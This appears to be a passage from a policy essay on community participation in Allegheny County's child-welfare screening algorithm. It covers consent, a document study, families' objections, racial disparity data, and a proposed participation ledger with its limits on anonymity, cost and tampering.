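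Nobody asked families for consent. Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, thought it "difficult — perhaps impossible" to design informed consent for such tools, partly because people may have to hand over their data to get essential services. They concluded that a report of possible harm to a child gives the county some grounds for looking at data it could already use. *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) went further and listed consent among the issues the county did not consider "areas of concern". A child-protection agency may not need parents' consent, but it then has to find evidence of endorsement elsewhere.

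The ethicists' approval is no substitute for the families' approval, because the ethicists did not speak for them. The advocacy group NCCPR (2022) also objected that one of the ethicists was a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators. The county's page lists Dare and a member of the design team as being at the University of Auckland. A county that calls a review "independent" should disclose this connection beside the claim, even though the connection doesn't prove bias.

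### What the document study found

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, October 2026) examines how public bodies write about participation, using 22 documents on three American deployments. Eight of the documents are about Allegheny: the 2014 request for proposals, the report on the tool's development, the ethical review with the county's response, two evaluations, two editions of the county's FAQ, and a 2024 policy document.

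They coded each document in five ways:

- **Voice:** whether it quotes affected people, paraphrases them, reduces them to a number or leaves them out.
- **Input language:** which words it uses for what people contributed, such as "feedback", "concerns" or "refusal".
- **Decision language:** which reasons it gives for the institution's decisions.
- **Position:** whether community views appear as a condition for acting or in an appendix.
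- **Absence:** what people said elsewhere that the document omits.

In the county's statement that it sought input through six meetings, the county is the only speaker and the number of meetings is the only detail. According to the consultants' evaluation, people at the community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had.

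The researchers looked for a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's data includes families who rely on public addiction treatment but may miss those who pay for private treatment. Pandey and Saxena found that no official document presents this objection as a design input "raised, received, considered, or rejected". They attribute the omission to how officials define input before a meeting starts, which excludes objections to the whole system, rather than to bad faith.

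The finding needs some qualification. Their quotation from the county's answers omits the next sentence, which mentions three open meetings, the county's best evidence of wider involvement. Their method called for one community-produced document per case, but the Allegheny list has none. They took the poverty objection from a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, so they compared the county's records with what researchers heard, not with what people said at the six meetings. Without minutes, an outsider can't tell whether nobody raised the objection there or nobody wrote it down.

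In January 2018 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also published a reply to the writer Virginia Eubanks, who had criticised such tools for profiling and punishing the poor, and said her account contained "numerous inaccuracies". The department's 2024 research summary lists several objections from parents and workers. Both documents answer outside critics and were published after the launch, so they do not show that the designers weighed families' objections when deciding whether to build the tool.

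### What families told researchers

Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of the tool's designers, co-wrote the 2019 study, so at least two designers knew of families' concerns by then. The researchers worked with a child-welfare agency and asked about specific design choices. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), participating families and workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses.

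For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether such tools should exist. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly child-welfare workers and parents with experience of the system. Of the 32 who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Participants feared more surveillance of poor and Black families, and some wanted agencies to give the money for these tools to families instead.

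These figures do not measure opinion in Allegheny. Most participants lived in New York or California, and the researchers recruited over a third of them through an organisation for affected parents. The workshops also included few people who had been in foster care as children, and such people may see the tool differently from parents.

The county wrote in its summary that the participants' concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that nobody had shown the participants evidence that such tools narrow racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about child welfare in general. Those are fair criticisms of the complaints about bias, but evidence about racial gaps cannot show that a parent is wrong to want the money spent on families.

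### Racial disparity with and without staff judgement

The evidence on race is disputed. Pandey and Saxena cite a finding that the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that staff using it reduced the gap to 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and the ten researchers who reported that finding repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

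| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff using the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main result held after the correction, but the tool alone, which had first seemed more accurate than staff who used it, now seemed slightly less accurate.

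The county replies that it never lets the tool decide alone, so the relevant comparison is between staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. In its 2024 summary, the county cites research in which the gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points, and says that before 2016 staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Both sides could be right, since the tool may help staff decide more fairly while staff correct some of the tool's disparities. In the corrected data, the overall gap barely changed after the tool was introduced, although this comparison doesn't account for other changes over the same period.

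These results matter for deciding whether to use the tool, but they are not evidence that the families it affects endorsed it, because a parent can accept that the tool narrowed the racial gap and still object to the county scoring her family.

### Why answerable objections are not enough

Some objections are easy to answer within a project. If a parent asks whether investigators will see the score, an official can say no. If a parent says claiming benefits should not count against a family, the county can reply, as it did in 2019, that for 45% of families, receiving benefits goes with a lower score than similar families get. But a parent who says the county should not score families at all is asking it to give up the project, and staff whose job is to improve the design may see that as outside the meeting's purpose.

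Suppose 20 parents attend a meeting. All of them oppose the tool, and 12 also ask who will see the scores. An official writes down the 12 questions and the correct answer, and the county reports 12 concerns raised and 12 resolved. The report would be identical if all 20 had welcomed the tool and 12 had asked the same question, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the parents all supported the tool or all opposed it.

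A child-welfare agency has good reasons not to let parents veto its methods. Some parents may be harming their children, and the children are affected people too. But the county could record the objection and overrule it openly: "Parents asked us not to use this tool. We are using it because we believe it will protect more children." That would defend the deployment honestly without implying that parents endorsed it. In Detroit, one of the other cases Pandey and Saxena studied, public reporting of a 2020 city council meeting recorded residents' opposition to police facial recognition. The council extended the contract anyway, but readers can see that it overruled residents who objected.

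### The participation ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposed a standard record of what people contribute to an AI system and what happens as a result. This "participation ledger" links seven kinds of entry, so that an auditor can follow a comment to a design change and then to a test of whether the change worked.

A parent in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues described having to claim welfare after a partner leaves: "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." The last column of the table shows how a hypothetical ledger in Allegheny would handle that complaint.

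| Entry | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | What someone said or made, their role, the limits of their consent and their pay | "Parent A" objects that benefit claims mark poor families as dangerous, allows the county to use the comment for testing only, and receives $50. |
| Change | What the designers altered, and which contributions prompted it | They remove benefit records from the model and cite Parent A's entry. |
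| Artifact | The exact version of the model, dataset or policy | Model version 4 |
| Test | A check that anyone with access can repeat | In 500 pairs of past reports that differ only in benefit claims, average scores must differ by less than one point. |
| Evaluation run | The result for one version | Version 4 passes. Version 5, which adds housing records, fails. |
| Voucher | A request to pause or limit a function | A parents' organisation asks the county to stop using version 5 until it passes. |
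| Credit | Recognition when a contribution proves useful later | The test has caught a fault, so Parent A earns a further payment. |

The test is the most useful part of the design. Like minutes, it records that someone complained, but it can also be rerun to check whether the problem has returned in a later version.

Vouchers bind a deployer only if it has agreed to obey them, through a contract or a control in its own release process. A steward, an organisation that recruits and represents participants, would issue them. Mushkani also drafted a purchasing clause under which a supplier that fails to deliver the ledger breaks its contract. Each deployer decides what credits are worth, and they are not a currency. The only payment in the sample entry is a fee of 50 Canadian dollars.

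Nobody has yet tested the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the data format, then looked for five kinds of evidence in documents from four urban AI projects, three of which Mushkani had helped write up. Only one project specified how it paid participants, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes. These results show that the documentation has gaps, but they don't show that public bodies would fill them.

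### The objection that does not become a test

The example covers only half of Parent A's complaint. If Parent A also wants the county to stop scoring families, no adjustment to the model can satisfy that request and no test can measure it. The ledger would contain the comment but not link it to any change. Mushkani requires every change to cite the contributions behind it, but does not require the deployer to respond to every contribution.

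The credits make this worse because they reward events such as a test catching a fault. A parent who suggests a workable test can earn repeatedly, while one who says "stop" gets the initial fee at most. This gives people a financial reason to raise the kind of objection the county can already handle.

Pandey and Saxena argue that, in general, more detailed logs still filter out the same objections as long as the institution chooses the categories. A voucher partly addresses this, because a steward could use one to request a pause on all scoring, and the ledger would then have to show how the county resolved the request. A simpler remedy would be to require a dated reply to every contribution, stating whether the county accepted or rejected it and why. An auditor could then count the people who had asked the county not to use the tool.

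### Anonymity, money and control

A ledger can include only people who were invited or who joined on their own. The audit of a South African mine missed communities that had not seen its notice, so even a perfect ledger of that audit would have omitted them. Mushkani replies that entries must state how organisers recruited people and who acted as intermediary, so that readers can see which groups are missing. This helps readers judge the evidence but doesn't supply the missing views. If 100 parents contributed in Allegheny, that would be fewer than one parent for every 100 relevant reports the hotline received in 2017.

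The hardest conflict is between keeping commenters anonymous and being able to trace their comments. A parent with an open case may fear that criticising the agency will count against her, and a call screener may fear losing her job. Stapleton and colleagues kept participants anonymous partly because agencies might retaliate against workers. But an auditor who can't trace a comment to a real person can't rule out that the deployer invented it.

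Mushkani proposes pseudonyms, payment through steward organisations and storage of sensitive text outside the ledger. The ledger would keep only a hash, a short code computed from the text, which would no longer match if anyone altered the text. These measures would hide contributors' identities from the public better than from the county. A caseworker could still recognise a mother from the date she called a hotline and the number of her children. It would be safer for an independent steward to keep the names and full comments and publish only grouped summaries, and for an outside auditor to interview a sample of consenting contributors. Parents would then not have to trust the agency that could take their children, though the public would have to trust the steward and the auditor.

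Withdrawal is also difficult, because the ledger is meant to be permanent. Mushkani acknowledges the conflict and leaves each organisation to set rules for removing material. Deleting the stored text while keeping its hash would preserve proof that an entry existed, though nobody could then check its contents.

Developing and evaluating the AFST cost $1,185,424, including $95,424 for the consultants' evaluation. Paying 200 parents $50 each would add $10,000, less than 1% of that total. Staff time for recording, testing and replying would probably cost much more than those payments. Mushkani's interview guide for future trials includes a question for officials about which three to five fields they would require first. The best fields for checking endorsement would be how organisers recruited people, what each person said, and how the deployer replied.

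Finally, the deployer may decide what goes into the record. Each entry can contain the hash of the one before it, so that editing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. This exposes tampering but not the absence of a complaint that staff never entered. Mushkani acknowledges this limit and suggests that stewards co-sign changes and withhold approval when links are missing. Giving every contributor a dated receipt would also help, because a parent could then prove that her objection was missing. Without such checks, an orderly ledger that omits objections could make participation washing more convincing.

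These checks would be stronger if a body outside the agency had power over the decision. In Oakland, California, the city council must consider advice from a privacy commission before it approves surveillance technology, so the police cannot just record residents' views and proceed. But a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested, and the commission, made up of nine volunteers, had no full-time staff to pursue them.
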